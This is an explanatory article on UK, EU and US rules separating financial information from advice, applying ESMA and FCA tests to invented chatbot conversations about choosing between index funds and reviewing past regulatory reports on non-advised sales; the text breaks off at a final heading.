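# Can an AI assistant give information without giving advice?

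## The advice line and the duties that depend on it

Financial regulation in the United Kingdom, as in most developed markets, treats information and advice about money as different services. Anyone may publish the charges on an investment fund, but a business that tells a particular saver to buy that fund generally needs authorisation and takes on duties to the saver that a publisher of charges does not have. The advice line is the boundary between giving information and recommending a course of action to a particular person. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer questions on both sides of this line, often in the same paragraph, and many tell their users that they offer information and not advice.

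Drift is a move from information to recommendation with no stated change of role. In an ordinary case, a woman of 52 with £20,000 in a savings account tells an assistant that she will not need the money for ten years, and asks which of two named funds is better for her. The assistant first says that it cannot give financial advice. It then lists what each fund holds and charges, and adds that shares have usually done better than cash over ten years. It ends by saying that, given her age and plans, the cheaper fund looks like the better fit. She may well not notice that it has gone from informing her to recommending a fund.

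Suppose she buys the fund, and three years later it has fallen by a third just as she has to replace her roof. Before telling her the same thing, a human adviser at an authorised firm would have had to ask whether she had other savings for that sort of expense, and a failure to ask would give her grounds for complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, could tell the firm to compensate her. If the firm had collapsed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) might pay instead. With a chatbot she may have none of these protections, depending on what kind of answer she got and who runs the assistant.

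### Information, generic advice and personal recommendations

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is the UK regulator for these questions. Firms told it that they understood the extremes but were unsure where the boundary between them lay. In *Retail investment advice* (2015), the FCA tried to put the definitions in one place. Some of the rules have changed since then, but the vocabulary is still standard.

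Information consists of facts, such as the price of a share, the terms of a contract or the past performance of a fund, without a judgement on what the person should do. According to the FCA, advice differs from information in "the element of opinion or judgement" on the adviser's part. The FCA warned that a firm may be giving advice if it selects facts to persuade, for example by supplying share prices in circumstances suggesting that now is a good time to sell. A recommendation conveyed through emphasis, selection or context is an implied recommendation. Another of the FCA's examples is "People like you buy this product". An assistant comparing two funds has to select facts, because users don't want the full prospectuses repeated to them, and an answer that concentrates on charges already favours the cheaper fund. Lawyers have detailed tests for deciding when favouring one option in this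 way becomes a recommendation.

Generic advice is advice that does not concern a particular investment. Examples include telling someone to buy shares in the oil sector, telling them to prefer shares to debt, and helping them with general financial planning. None of this is regulated. If an assistant that promises "no advice" tells the woman to move her savings out of cash and into shares, it has advised her in the ordinary sense, on probably the largest decision in the conversation, but it has not given regulated advice. The FCA's view is that generic advice becomes part of the regulated advice when it comes with a recommendation of a particular investment. The remark about shares and cash could therefore become part of regulated advice if the assistant went on to recommend a specific product.

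A personal recommendation has three elements. The firm makes it to a person in their capacity as an investor or potential investor (or as agent for one). The firm presents it as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances. It concerns certain steps, such as buying or selling, in relation to a particular investment. The second element can depend on how the recommendation comes across, so recommending a product that is wrong for the customer can still be a personal recommendation.

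Some advice is regulated without being a personal recommendation. A bulletin that tells all its readers to buy shares in a named company is regulated advice because it addresses the merits of buying a specific investment, but it is not a personal recommendation because it takes no account of any one reader. This distinction has mattered mainly for businesses without authorisation since January 2018, when the Treasury narrowed the regulated activity for most authorised firms to personal recommendations. The wider definition still applies to everyone else, including technology companies with no authorisation.

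### Selling without advice

Firms can sell investments and insurance without recommending anything, and much of the market works this way. The most basic form is the execution-only service, in which the client decides what to order and the firm carries out the order or passes it on. The firm gives no advice and does not assess whether the client understands the product.

A non-advised sale is any sale in which the firm says it makes no recommendation and the customer decides. The firm may still explain a great deal. The FCA's *Advised and non-advised sales*, a page of instructions for firms, gives the example of telling a client that they should have household contents insurance. This is not an advised sale if the firm doesn't name an insurer or a policy and the statement isn't connected to the sale of a contract. The page also tells firms that their staff should avoid answering "what do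 you think?" or "which one is best?", because the answer could involve a personal recommendation and so turn the sale into an advised one. A telephone salesman can learn to deflect those two questions, but people ask chatbots much the same things, and an assistant that deflected them every time would seem broken to most users.

In a guided sale, questions, filters or a script lead the customer towards a product. Firms usually use a decision tree, which the FCA describes as a sequence of scripted questions, prepared in advance, that narrows the options as the customer answers. A decision tree can deliver either generic advice or a personal recommendation. It stays short of a personal recommendation if it only helps customers to choose for themselves and avoids any judgement that a product, or a list of products, is suitable for them. A comparison website that lists the products meeting criteria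 the customer has picked will normally meet this test. A chatbot's position is harder because the customer often supplies no criteria. The woman with £20,000 asked which was better for her without specifying a criterion such as charges under 0.2%, so somebody or something has to decide what "better" means.

### The suitability duty, and the lighter test

A firm that makes a personal recommendation has a suitability duty, which means it must learn the customer's circumstances and recommend only what fits them. For the woman considering two funds, the process would go roughly as follows.

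1. The adviser gathers facts: income, regular commitments, debts, other savings and investments, and what she knows about investing. How much is necessary varies, and a simple product calls for less than a complex or risky one. The FCA's 2015 guidance tells firms not to treat this as a matter of ticking boxes. It does let a firm offering limited advice ask whether she wants her existing investments considered. If she says no, and the firm has reason to think she understands what that means, it may ask less about them. If she is unsure, the firm should not carry on with the limited process.
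2. The adviser establishes her objectives. "Ten years" is a start, but the adviser would want to know what the money is for and how firm the date is.
3. The adviser assesses risk, which has two sides. One is how much uncertainty she is willing to accept. The other is her capacity for loss, meaning how far the investment could fall before it damaged her standard of living or her plans. £20,000 on top of a paid-off house and a good pension is a different sum from £20,000 that is everything she has. The adviser must also judge whether she has the experience and knowledge to understand the risks.
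4. The adviser matches a product to all of this, and needs a reasonable basis for believing that it fits. If the firm could not obtain the necessary information, it may not make a recommendation at all.
5. The adviser records the reasons. A firm must be able to demonstrate suitability afterwards, and a retail client will generally receive a written report explaining why the product suits them and what its drawbacks are.

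The woman gave the assistant only three facts to set against that list: her age, the sum and the number of years. Nick Eatock, chief executive of the software company Intelliflo, says in Brown, *Warnings sounded as OpenAI launches US-based financial planning tool*, that an AI system can work only with what it is given, and that most people "simply don't know what a complete financial fact find requires". An assistant can ask about debts and pensions, so this is a weak criticism of the technology, but it does expose an awkward choice. If an assistant asks all the questions an adviser would ask, it starts to look like an adviser, and whatever it then says about a product is visibly based on the user's circumstances, which is one of the marks of a personal recommendation. If it asks nothing, it stays further from the advice line, but any recommendation it slips into making will be based on almost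 no knowledge of the person.

The appropriateness test gives much weaker protection. It applies when a customer wants to buy a complex investment product without advice, and it covers only the customer's relevant knowledge and experience. A firm might ask whether the customer has traded such products before and understands that losses can exceed the deposit. It does not have to ask whether the customer can afford those losses or what the money is for, so someone who understands a leveraged product can pass even if they are about to put their rent money into it. If the answers show too little knowledge or experience, the firm must warn the customer that the product may not be appropriate, but the customer can still ask to go ahead.

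### What a customer gives up

When nobody gives advice, the customer has to judge whether a product is suitable. Most of the difference in redress follows from this, because an ombudsman can consider whether advice was suitable only if there was advice.

| What the customer receives | What the provider must find out first | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A personal recommendation from an authorised firm | Objectives, finances, knowledge and experience | A complaint to the ombudsman that the advice was unsuitable; possibly the FSCS if the firm has failed |
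| A non-advised sale of a complex product | Knowledge and experience | A complaint mainly about the test, the warnings or the information |
| An execution-only order | Nothing about fit | A complaint mainly about how the firm handled the order |
| An answer from a general-purpose assistant, on the FCA's view | Nothing | No ombudsman and no FSCS; perhaps a claim under general consumer law |

A customer who buys without advice from an authorised firm (the third row) loses the suitability duty but keeps other protections. The firm still answers to the ombudsman and is still subject to the Consumer Duty, which requires it to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to communicate so that they can make properly informed decisions. The user of a general-purpose assistant (the fourth row) has none of these protections. Sheldon Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial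 services*, a review for the FCA, notes that consumer protection law may sometimes help such a person, but he also cites a Law Commission finding that its effectiveness can depend on context and that it may need reform. I would not want to rely on it for a claim over a fund that merely did badly.

Saying nothing also carries risks. The FCA found in its work before 2015 that some firms had become so cautious that they withheld information that could have kept customers out of trouble. Only about 9% of UK consumers take regulated financial advice, according to Mills, so for most people the realistic alternative to a chatbot's answer is a search engine, a relative or nothing.

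### Two kinds of assistant

A general-purpose assistant is a conversational AI that its maker did not build for any one regulated service. A firm's assistant is one that a bank, insurer, broker or other authorised firm offers to its customers. The FCA treats the two kinds of assistant very differently, even though the same model can power both and both can produce the same sentence about the same fund.

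For regulatory purposes, what a firm's assistant tells a customer counts as coming from the firm. The FCA does not plan extra rules for AI and relies on the ones that already bind firms. Firms also remain responsible for AI services that third parties provide, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). So if a bank's assistant tells a customer that a particular fund suits her, the bank has probably made a personal recommendation, and it needs both permission to give advice and evidence that it met the suitability duty. NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows were in the first group to join the FCA's scheme for testing AI in live markets, where the applications on trial include some that provide financial advice.

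The FCA set out its position on general-purpose assistants in its March 2026 perimeter report. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation from those that do not. The FCA says people who use ChatGPT or Claude for help with financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice" and do not currently have ombudsman or FSCS protection. But a model deployed specifically to provide financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter". The FCA draws this distinction because general-purpose tools "aren't set up" to help consumers with financial advice, research or decisions.

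Drawing the line by a tool's purpose is convenient but fits the definitions badly. As Mills describes the perimeter, a business falls inside it if it carries on a specified activity in relation to a specified investment, continuously and for commercial purposes, whatever technology it uses. The definition of regulated advice likewise depends on what someone was told, about which investment and in what capacity, not on what the tool was for. On that reading, a business whose paid chatbot regularly tells people which named fund to buy looks like it is giving regulated advice. Gareth Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", and he seems to be right about that much. However, the provider sells access to a tool that writes about anything, so it is arguably not in the business of advising on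 investments merely because some users ask the tool for such advice. FCA guidance on the perimeter cannot settle the matter, because it does not bind the courts.

The distinction also gets harder to apply as general-purpose products add specialised features. Brown reports that OpenAI has launched a financial planning tool inside ChatGPT in the United States. A British version would place a tool set up for something very close to financial advice inside an assistant that was not set up for such advice.

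The FCA is leaving the advice line where it is for now. Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, said in Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) that the regulator would not press for new legislation. Mills did not recommend moving the perimeter immediately either, but he proposed a review of general-purpose models within three to six months, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The FCA has asked AI providers for better labelling. Grice's *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (2026) reports an October 2026 speech in which Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, called for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers".

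A bank whose assistant drifts into a recommendation may face complaints, compensation and enforcement. The maker of a general-purpose assistant faces much less, as long as the FCA's reading holds. Regulated firms have complained to Mills that they are not allowed to offer personal support that unregulated platforms provide freely. Given these incentives, one would expect regulated firms' assistants to hold back more, but this needs to be checked against evidence.

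### What it would take to believe the promise

A promise to give information without advice can fail in more than one way, and evidence that it holds in one respect is weak evidence that it holds in the others. Asking whether an assistant can credibly make this promise therefore involves three separate questions.

Whether an assistant refrains from recommending depends on everything it writes in the conversation, not just the opening line. The disclaimer in the woman's chat stopped being accurate after two or three sentences. A test should measure whether the assistant still avoids making a recommendation when a user has told it her age and savings and asks for the third time what it would do in her place.

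Users may not realize that an assistant has refrained from giving advice. It might give only facts and still leave them believing that it had picked a fund for them. They might also understand that it gave only facts but assume that a regulator oversees that information. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. A disclaimer addresses only these misunderstandings. It doesn't stop the assistant from making recommendations, and a user who has read it may reasonably give more weight to the specific, friendly answer below it than to the disclaimer itself.

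Outsiders could often check whether older forms of non-advised selling avoided giving advice. A decision tree's questions are written in advance, so a supervisor can read every branch before the first customer uses it. An advised sale leaves a file containing the adviser's reasons. An assistant based on a language model composes each answer afresh and can respond differently to two users who ask the same thing in different words. A provider that says its assistant gives no advice also has no reason to keep a suitability record. An outsider can put test questions to the assistant, but the answers show only how it handled those questions on that day. The provider holds the logs of real conversations. The FCA can demand them from a bank as part of ordinary supervision, but it does not supervise the makers of general-purpose assistants in that way.

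## The legal tests for a recommendation, applied to one conversation

Whether an assistant has kept a promise to give no advice depends on what counts as advice. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, gives the most detailed public answer for investments. Its *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) explains how supervisors should interpret the definition in MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services.

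The briefing is not binding, and the UK has left the EU, but British firms would recognise most of it. It updates a 2010 document by ESMA's predecessor. The FCA's *FG15/1* (2015), the guidance behind the British terms "generic advice" and "personal recommendation", uses the same five tests, taken from that document. In the briefing, an "advisor" can be an automated system that deals with clients, and a supervisor can apply the tests to a business that has no authorisation.

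### ESMA's five tests

A service is investment advice only if the answer to all five of these questions is yes.

1. Recommendation: does the firm suggest a course of action, openly or by implication?
2. Particular product: does the suggestion concern a transaction in one or more specific financial instruments, such as a named fund?
3. Personal fit: does the firm present the suggestion as suitable for the person, or base it on their circumstances? Either is enough.
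4. Not only public: does the suggestion reach the person other than through a message issued exclusively to the public?
5. Investor: is the person an investor or potential investor, or acting as an agent for one?

In a private chat about a named fund, the last two tests are almost always met. ESMA tells supervisors to assume that anyone who receives a recommendation to buy, sell or hold an investment is an investor unless the circumstances clearly show otherwise, even if the advice was free. Recommendations made only to the public, as in newspaper columns, broadcasts and posters, are exempt. The 2010 version also exempted recommendations issued exclusively "through distribution channels", and a website operator might have argued that this covered its site. That exemption has since been removed, and ESMA now lists interactive software among the ways of giving advice.

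A suggestion to hold a fund, or not to buy it, meets the particular-product test just as a suggestion to buy it does. A shortlist also counts, so telling a client that any of three named shares would suit their needs equally well is still advice. Generic advice, such as a preference for bonds over shares, normally falls outside the definition until the firm points to an instrument within that class.

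That leaves the recommendation and personal-fit tests to decide most conversations with an assistant.

### How facts become a recommendation

ESMA separates information from advice much as the FCA does. Its main example of an implied recommendation is special emphasis, as when a firm tells a client about one preselected product, calls it "best in class", and mentions its awards and high ratings from well-known data providers. Even if every statement is accurate, the choice of what to mention can amount to a recommendation.

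An assistant that compares funds runs the same risk. ESMA lists comparing asset classes as an example of objective information, but warns that comparing specific products could result in a recommendation.

A statement can also imply personal fit. The FCA and ESMA both give the example of "people like you", which ESMA applies to a firm that uses the phrase to highlight one of several products. The FCA also lists "this is what I would do if I were you", which is close to what many people ask a chatbot to tell them.

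Filters are harder to classify, because a search tool and an adviser can both start by asking questions. ESMA looks at what the firm said about the service beforehand, the type of questions, who guides the client through them, and whether particular products stand out at the end. As with the FCA's decision trees, the critical factor is whether customers choose for themselves. In one of ESMA's examples, a client searches hundreds of funds by choosing shares, the technology sector and the highest risk score, and only one fund remains. Showing that one fund is not advice, because the client chose every criterion and the firm did not steer the choice.

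In its 2015 examples, the FCA draws the line in much the same place. A website that lets customers filter funds by riskiness makes no personal recommendation, since everyone who picks "high risk" sees the same list. A website that filters by age, marital status, debts, other assets and retirement plans does make one, because it selects what would be good for the customer as well as what the customer asked to see.

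These tests depend on how the conversation would look to an outside observer. Under ESMA's approach, a recommendation meets the personal-fit test if a reasonable observer would think the firm was presenting it as suitable or basing it on the client's circumstances. The FCA reports that the English courts apply a similar test, asking what an impartial observer would conclude from "what passed between the parties", with due regard to the regulatory regime and guidance. The customer's own impression is important evidence but not decisive. The test is in one respect easier to apply to a chatbot, because the transcript records nearly everything that passed between the parties, which is rarely true of a meeting in a bank branch.

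### Disclaimers, unused facts and the non-advised label

ESMA accepts that disclaimers have some use. For example, a firm that has previously advised a client might use one to make clear that this time it is only sending information. But a firm that tells a client its product would suit their needs has presented the product as suitable, and a disclaimer saying this is not advice would be unlikely to change that. The FCA takes the same view of what it calls a "legalistic disclaimer". It wants the material itself to explain prominently how limited the service is and that the customer may end up with an unsuitable product.

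The worked case closest to a chatbot concerns an invented social media influencer, John, who holds a weekly question session for about 2,000 viewers. He opens with a disclaimer that nothing he says is investment advice. A viewer called Andrea asks whether she should buy more of a share that has fallen 15%. John tells everyone who already owns the share to be patient and hold on to it. He then tells Andrea that it makes sense for her to keep buying because she is young, has money left to invest and can take some risk. ESMA classifies the remark to all the shareholders as a general recommendation and the remark to Andrea as investment advice. Both remarks came in the same reply, under the same disclaimer and in front of the same audience, so the difference was John's use of Andrea's circumstances.

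Firms also cannot avoid the label by ignoring what they know. If a firm has gathered relevant facts about a client, and the client could reasonably expect it to be using them, ESMA will treat any recommendation as based on those facts. A clause in the client agreement saying that the firm won't use them is not enough to prevent this. But someone who gave a bank their details for a mortgage cannot reasonably assume that its online share-dealing service is using them. The expectation is stronger when the client returns through the same channel for a similar service. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations seems much closer to this second case, particularly if its provider advertises the memory as a feature.

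It is also not enough for a firm to describe a service as "non-advised" in its documents. ESMA expects the firm's controls, staff training and client information to match the description, and it expects the people who design and run online systems to understand which service they are meant to provide. In Westpac v ASIC, the Australian courts likewise did not treat a firm's description of its telephone calls as decisive. For an assistant, the equivalent of staff training would presumably be the model's training and instructions, plus some check on whether it follows them.

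### Article 53 catches more than the EU definition

Britain defines regulated advice in Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order, which lists the financial activities that need authorisation. As set out in *Part II Specified Activities*, paragraph (1) covers advice to an investor or potential investor on "the merits" of buying, selling, holding or otherwise dealing in a particular investment. It applies even if the advice isn't tailored to the person, and it has no general exemption for advice to the public. Holding was added later and does not appear in *Chapter XII Advising on Investments* (2017), the version in force that November.

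Since 2018, the narrower test has applied to most authorised firms, those that are "appropriately authorised". According to the FCA's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments*, part of its manual on the regulatory perimeter, such a firm has permission for some regulated activity other than advising.

Suppose a bank's assistant and a technology company's assistant both write that a named fund is good value, without referring to the user. The bank has made no personal recommendation, so it has not given regulated advice, but the technology company has given an opinion on the merits of a particular investment, which is what Article 53(1) describes. Oddly, on the wording alone, the law is stricter with the company that has no authorisation. The FCA's view of general-purpose assistants therefore has to rest on something else.

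Whether a statement counts as advice depends a good deal on whose opinion it contains. In the FCA's examples, a website that sorts funds by its own assessment of their riskiness is likely to be giving regulated advice, because it has applied skill and judgement. If it copies the risk level from each product's disclosure document, it is probably only giving information. Similarly, a star rating that the website works out itself is more likely to be advice than one it passes on from an outside agency without endorsing it. An assistant that quotes a fund's published charge is only copying, but if it calls the charge reasonable, it adds its own judgement.

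The FCA has applied similar reasoning to AI businesses. DRCF's *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (2025) contains informal advice that the FCA gave, through a forum of UK regulators, to a company making software for financial advisers. The FCA said that the person responsible for providing software that generates buy, sell or hold signals on particular investments is generally giving advice. The exception is when users control the parameters and inputs so much that the signals are really their own. Someone who types "which of these is better for me?" has supplied inputs but set hardly any parameters.

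The DRCF's later informal advice in *Regulatory Considerations for Building AI-Powered Accessible Digital Services* (2025) mentions only the two extremes of personal recommendations and factual, generic information. It omits impersonal opinions about a named fund, which carry the most risk for an unauthorised business under Article 53(1).

### Calls to action and impersonal publishing in the United States

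American rules for brokers use factors rather than a list of conditions that must all be met. In 2001 the brokers' self-regulator, now called FINRA, issued guidance on online communications. The factors include whether a customer could reasonably view a message as a "call to action" and whether it would reasonably influence them to trade a particular security or group of securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept this approach in 2019 for Regulation Best Interest, its conduct rule for brokers. The more closely a firm tailors a message to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely the message is to count as a recommendation.

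The 2001 guidance also gave examples. A search engine that customers directed themselves, covering a broad range of shares and funds, did not make recommendations, but a tool that took in a customer's goal, age, finances and risk tolerance and displayed specific securities to buy or sell did. These two cases are nearly the same as the FCA's filters, although the American test is a matter of degree.

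Investment advisers come under a different statute, which excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications of general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in Lowe v. SEC (1985). Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after criminal convictions but kept publishing newsletters that recommended securities. The Court held that he could continue because the newsletters offered impersonal commentary that was not tailored to any client's portfolio. In Britain, an unauthorised publisher of the same newsletters would probably be giving regulated advice.

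The reasoning in Lowe is of limited help to a chatbot's provider, because an answer written for one person, using facts that person has just typed in, isn't impersonal in the way the newsletters were. The provider could argue that its model is a kind of publication, open to everyone and written for nobody in particular. That may be a fair description of the model before anyone uses it, but it doesn't describe such an answer.

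### A conversation about £16,000

Martin and the funds in this example are invented. Martin is 41 and has £16,000 in a cash savings account. He tells an assistant that he is thinking of investing it in one of two index funds (funds that track a market instead of trying to beat it) and asks what he should know about them. Larkfield World holds only shares and charges 0.12% a year. Larkfield Mixed holds 60% shares and 40% bonds and charges 0.22% a year. The assistant begins by saying that it can give information but not financial advice.

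The assistant then lists the charges, which come to about £19 a year on Martin's money for Larkfield World and about £35 for Larkfield Mixed. It asks what the money is for and how he would feel if the investment fell sharply. Martin replies that it is for retirement, that he won't need it for at least fifteen years, and that he could sit through some bad years. The assistant tells him that, given all this, Larkfield World fits him better, and gives him a link to the application form for that fund.

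| Step | Recommendation | Particular product | Personal fit | Not only public | Investor | Result under ESMA's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists both charges | No | Both funds named | No | Yes | Yes | Information |
| Asks about his goals | No | No | Facts gathered, nothing suggested | Yes | Yes | Not advice |
| Says which fund fits him | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Investment advice |
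| Links to one application | Yes, read with the previous step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part of the same advice |

Listing the charges is not advice, even though the assistant calculated them for Martin's own £16,000. In another of ESMA's cases, a firm presents five funds neutrally and offers a simulator where clients can enter their target sum and end date. The firm is not advising, because the simulator favours no fund. Martin's assistant likewise gave only the charges for each of the two funds.

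A few more words would change this. If the assistant added "so Larkfield World is better value", it would be giving an opinion on merits, and an unauthorised provider would then probably fall within the wording of Article 53(1). Under ESMA's tests, it would be arguable whether the assistant had implied that the fund suited Martin. If it added "so Larkfield World is better value for you", there would be little doubt that it had. The words "for you" supply the personal fit, which EU law requires but Article 53(1) does not.

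Asking Martin about his goals is not a recommendation, though a leading question could be one, such as "Is this long-term money, the kind people like you put into Larkfield World?" Even a neutral question affects what follows, because once Martin has answered, he can reasonably expect the assistant to use his answers, and any later preference for one fund will look as if it is based on them. For example, the fund's own literature says "Larkfield World is designed for people investing for ten years or more". If the assistant repeats that sentence before Martin mentions his fifteen years, it is stating a fact about a product, but if it does so afterwards, it comes close to telling him which fund to buy.

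The assistant could have told Martin which questions to think about without asking for his answers. The FCA considered a website with pop-up boxes that prompt customers to think about their health, finances and retirement date before buying. It found that the boxes did not make a personal recommendation, and that they were unlikely to be regulated advice as long as they contained objective information. But Martin may volunteer his circumstances anyway, as people tend to in conversation, and that doesn't happen with a pop-up box.

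The assistant's statement that Larkfield World fits Martin better meets all five tests. ESMA describes a website that differs from its neutral five-fund example by little more than a button marked "Find out which fund is suitable for you". When a user clicks it, the site asks a few questions about goals, time horizon and risk, then highlights one or more funds with the words "these funds might be suitable for you". This is investment advice. Several obvious ways of softening the assistant's answer to Martin would still be advice, for similar reasons.

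| The assistant's sentence about the funds | Still investment advice? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Larkfield World fits you better, but this is not financial advice." | Yes | The disclaimer leaves the suggestion in place |
| "Larkfield World might fit you better." | Yes | ESMA's website said only "might be suitable" |
| "People in your position tend to choose Larkfield World." | Yes | It implies that the fund suits him |
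| "Either fund would suit you." | Yes | Several named products can be recommended together |
| "Larkfield World is the better fund." | Probably | He has just given his circumstances and can expect them to count |
| "At your age, shares make more sense than a mix." | Probably | Only one of the two funds is all shares |
| "Larkfield World costs less; Larkfield Mixed holds fewer shares." | No | It gives a fact about each fund and leaves the choice to him |

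The sentence about shares and a mix would be generic advice in most settings. But this conversation is about only two funds, so advice to prefer shares identifies one of them without naming it. A general remark about asset classes is therefore safer before the user has narrowed the choice to particular products.

The last sentence in the table is the smallest change that works. It replaces "fits you better" with one fact about each fund. Martin can now say which difference matters more to him. If he says cost, he has chosen the criterion, so the assistant can tell him that Larkfield World is cheaper. It should not tell him that cost is the right thing for someone like him to care about.

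A link may be harmless by itself, but what came before it can make it part of a recommendation. ESMA discusses an alert that a share has reached a certain price. Alone, the alert could be just information, but if the firm earlier recommended selling at that price, the alert is one step in a longer process of recommendation. The link to Larkfield World follows an explicit statement that the fund fits Martin, so it is part of that advice. Under the American approach, the link would probably be the clearest call to action in the conversation.

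Even if the assistant had used the neutral sentence, linking to only one fund would still have favoured that fund. The smallest correction is to link to both in the same form, or to wait until Martin says which he has chosen. Even after that correction, a firm that takes customers to an application form needs to consider whether it is arranging deals in investments, a regulated activity that does not depend on giving advice. The FCA told the software company that it might be doing this, in the informal advice reported by the DRCF.

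### Whether anyone could program these tests

A developer might object that these tests are too imprecise to build into a product. ESMA repeatedly says that something "could" amount to a recommendation "depending on the circumstances". It lists factors for judging filters but doesn't weight them, and it describes its worked cases as simplified examples that do not replace a case-by-case assessment.

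Regulators have published a fair number of worked cases, many of them in pairs that differ in a single feature. ESMA's five-fund website changes category when the firm adds the suitability button. In a 2015 table, the FCA judges versions of one imaginary firm's website as it adds risk categories, star ratings, filters and personal questions. The FCA now keeps examples like these in its perimeter manual, with separate answers for firms that are appropriately authorised and firms that are not. A developer could use the published cases to test whether an assistant, or a second model reviewing its drafts, classifies them correctly, without having to turn "special emphasis" into a formula.

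The reply is persuasive about the most important sentence in Martin's conversation, "Larkfield World fits you better." That is clearly a recommendation, and a competent reviewer, human or automated, should catch it. The reply is less persuasive about the rest of the exchange, because almost all the published cases concern fixed screens. The FCA also based its 2015 verdicts on the assumption that the firm does nothing outside the example to suggest that it is recommending a product. A web page can satisfy that assumption indefinitely, but in a conversation the next question may introduce a new fact about the user, and an answer that was neutral a minute earlier then has to be classified again.

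A developer could settle for a cautious rule under which the assistant gives the same facts about every product, lets the user choose the criteria, and never ranks named products for a particular person. The rule could be written down and tested, and it would have kept the assistant from advising Martin. But it would also stop the assistant from telling him some things he might badly need to hear. The FCA gives the example of a firm that believes some customers are in a poorly performing fund with poor prospects. The firm may send them facts about the fund's performance and a range of alternatives, but if it tells them which alternative may suit their circumstances, it is making a personal recommendation.

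The rule would also need updating. The FCA has yet to revise its perimeter manual for targeted support, the new regime that lets authorised firms make suggestions designed for groups of similar customers. *CP26/10* (2026), an FCA consultation that closed in May, proposed making simplified forms of advice easier for firms to give. A bank may therefore soon be able to lawfully give Martin more help in choosing than the neutral sentence does, provided it is willing to say that it is offering more than information.

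## Supervisors' reviews of guided and non-advised sales

Long before chatbots, firms used call centres and websites to try to help customers like Martin choose a product without taking on an adviser's duties. British regulators inspected several of these attempts, and their reports give some idea of what happens when a seller who has promised not to recommend anything has to talk to a customer.

### Guided sales and simplified advice

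In 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, was planning to raise professional standards for advisers. It worried that higher standards would leave less advice available to people with modest savings, so it suggested a simpler service called "primary advice". Many respondents feared a new wave of mis-selling, because customers might not understand how little the service covered. In April 2008 the FSA dropped the name and proposed "guided sales" instead. The firm would provide information without making a recommendation, and some customers would go on to buy.

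This version lasted seven months, until the FSA split it into "non-advised guided sales" and "simplified advice" in November 2008. According to the FSA's *Retail Distribution Review* (2008), some of the firms that came forward with designs wanted to offer only information, while others wanted to include a personal recommendation because they doubted that enough customers would buy without one. The FSA created no new regime for either type of service. Simplified advice carried the same suitability duty as any other advice, although a firm could ask fewer questions when the customer's need was simple.

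The FSA had seen services that their designers meant to be non-advised but that would have counted as investment advice, because the process "added up to an implicit 'personal recommendation'". This happened even though the designers had planned the process in advance, with no customer pressing for an answer. The FSA did not say how many such designs it had seen or what was in them, and most firms' plans were at an early stage.

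The FSA suggested that firms worried about liability might be safer giving advice openly. A process outside its definition of regulated advice could still be advice under the general law, and the ombudsman or a court might treat it that way. Many firms concluded the opposite. By 2014 several major firms had decided that simplified advice was not commercially viable, partly because an automated process could give unsuitable recommendations to a whole group of customers and leave the firm liable to everyone in it. Some built non-advised services instead.

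### Thirteen firms and a misread survey

The FCA's review *Developments in the distribution of retail investments* (TR14/10, 2014) mainly examined those services. Supervisors visited 13 firms, including banks, life insurers, investment platforms and intermediaries. They looked at how each firm had designed its service and whether the design supported good results for customers. They did not directly assess those results, and they did not review the content of firms' appropriateness tests.

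Most of the firms had worked out who their service was for. One noticed that many customers were investing outside an ISA, a tax-free account, when they still had allowance left. It added a prominent warning that explained the advantages of an ISA and asked them to confirm or reconsider their choice. Another firm stressed the importance of repaying unsecured debts before investing, and neither had to tell customers which fund to buy.

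Other firms were so wary of giving advice that they left out useful information and tools, though the FCA did not say how many did this. These firms had some reason to hesitate, since a default or nudge that protects a customer from a bad decision can also look like a recommendation. But a firm that removes the tool keeps its promise not to advise by being less useful, and its customers have no way of knowing what was left out.

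Only one passage in the review deals directly with conversations drifting into personal recommendations. It describes a firm whose call handlers answered queries and placed transactions. The firm recognised that handlers might make personal recommendations by accident, so it trained them with real examples of what they could and could not say, recorded every call, and regularly monitored calls. The FCA presented this as good practice but gave no figure for how often the monitoring caught handlers straying, so the size of the risk is unknown from this example.

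A stronger claim in the trade press, that the FCA had "found execution-only services have strayed into giving advice" (Reichman, *Advice vs guidance*), appears to rest on a misreading. Such a finding would be the most direct evidence of drift in any of these reviews. The article quotes a passage from GC14/3, the guidance consultation that the FCA published alongside TR14/10. The passage describes a survey of more than 4,000 people with over £5,000 to invest, conducted after new rules for advisers took effect at the end of 2012. About 2% of the sample had moved from services that gave personal recommendations to services that did not, and about 4% had moved the other way. These figures describe customers choosing a different kind of service, and the consultation reports no finding that execution-only firms had crossed the advice line.

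Tobin Ashby, a lawyer, made a better-founded complaint in Pinsent Masons' *FCA retail investment advice consultation*. The FCA had originally said it would look at whether non-advised and simplified models were "delivering good outcomes for consumers", but Ashby argued that the two papers barely covered how non-advised services served their customers and concentrated on defining a personal recommendation. The scope of TR14/10 supports this. The FCA did commission interviews and workshops with 92 people who had bought without a recommendation, and most seemed to have made broadly appropriate choices. But a qualitative study of that size can't establish how well the services worked.

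### Steering without a recommendation

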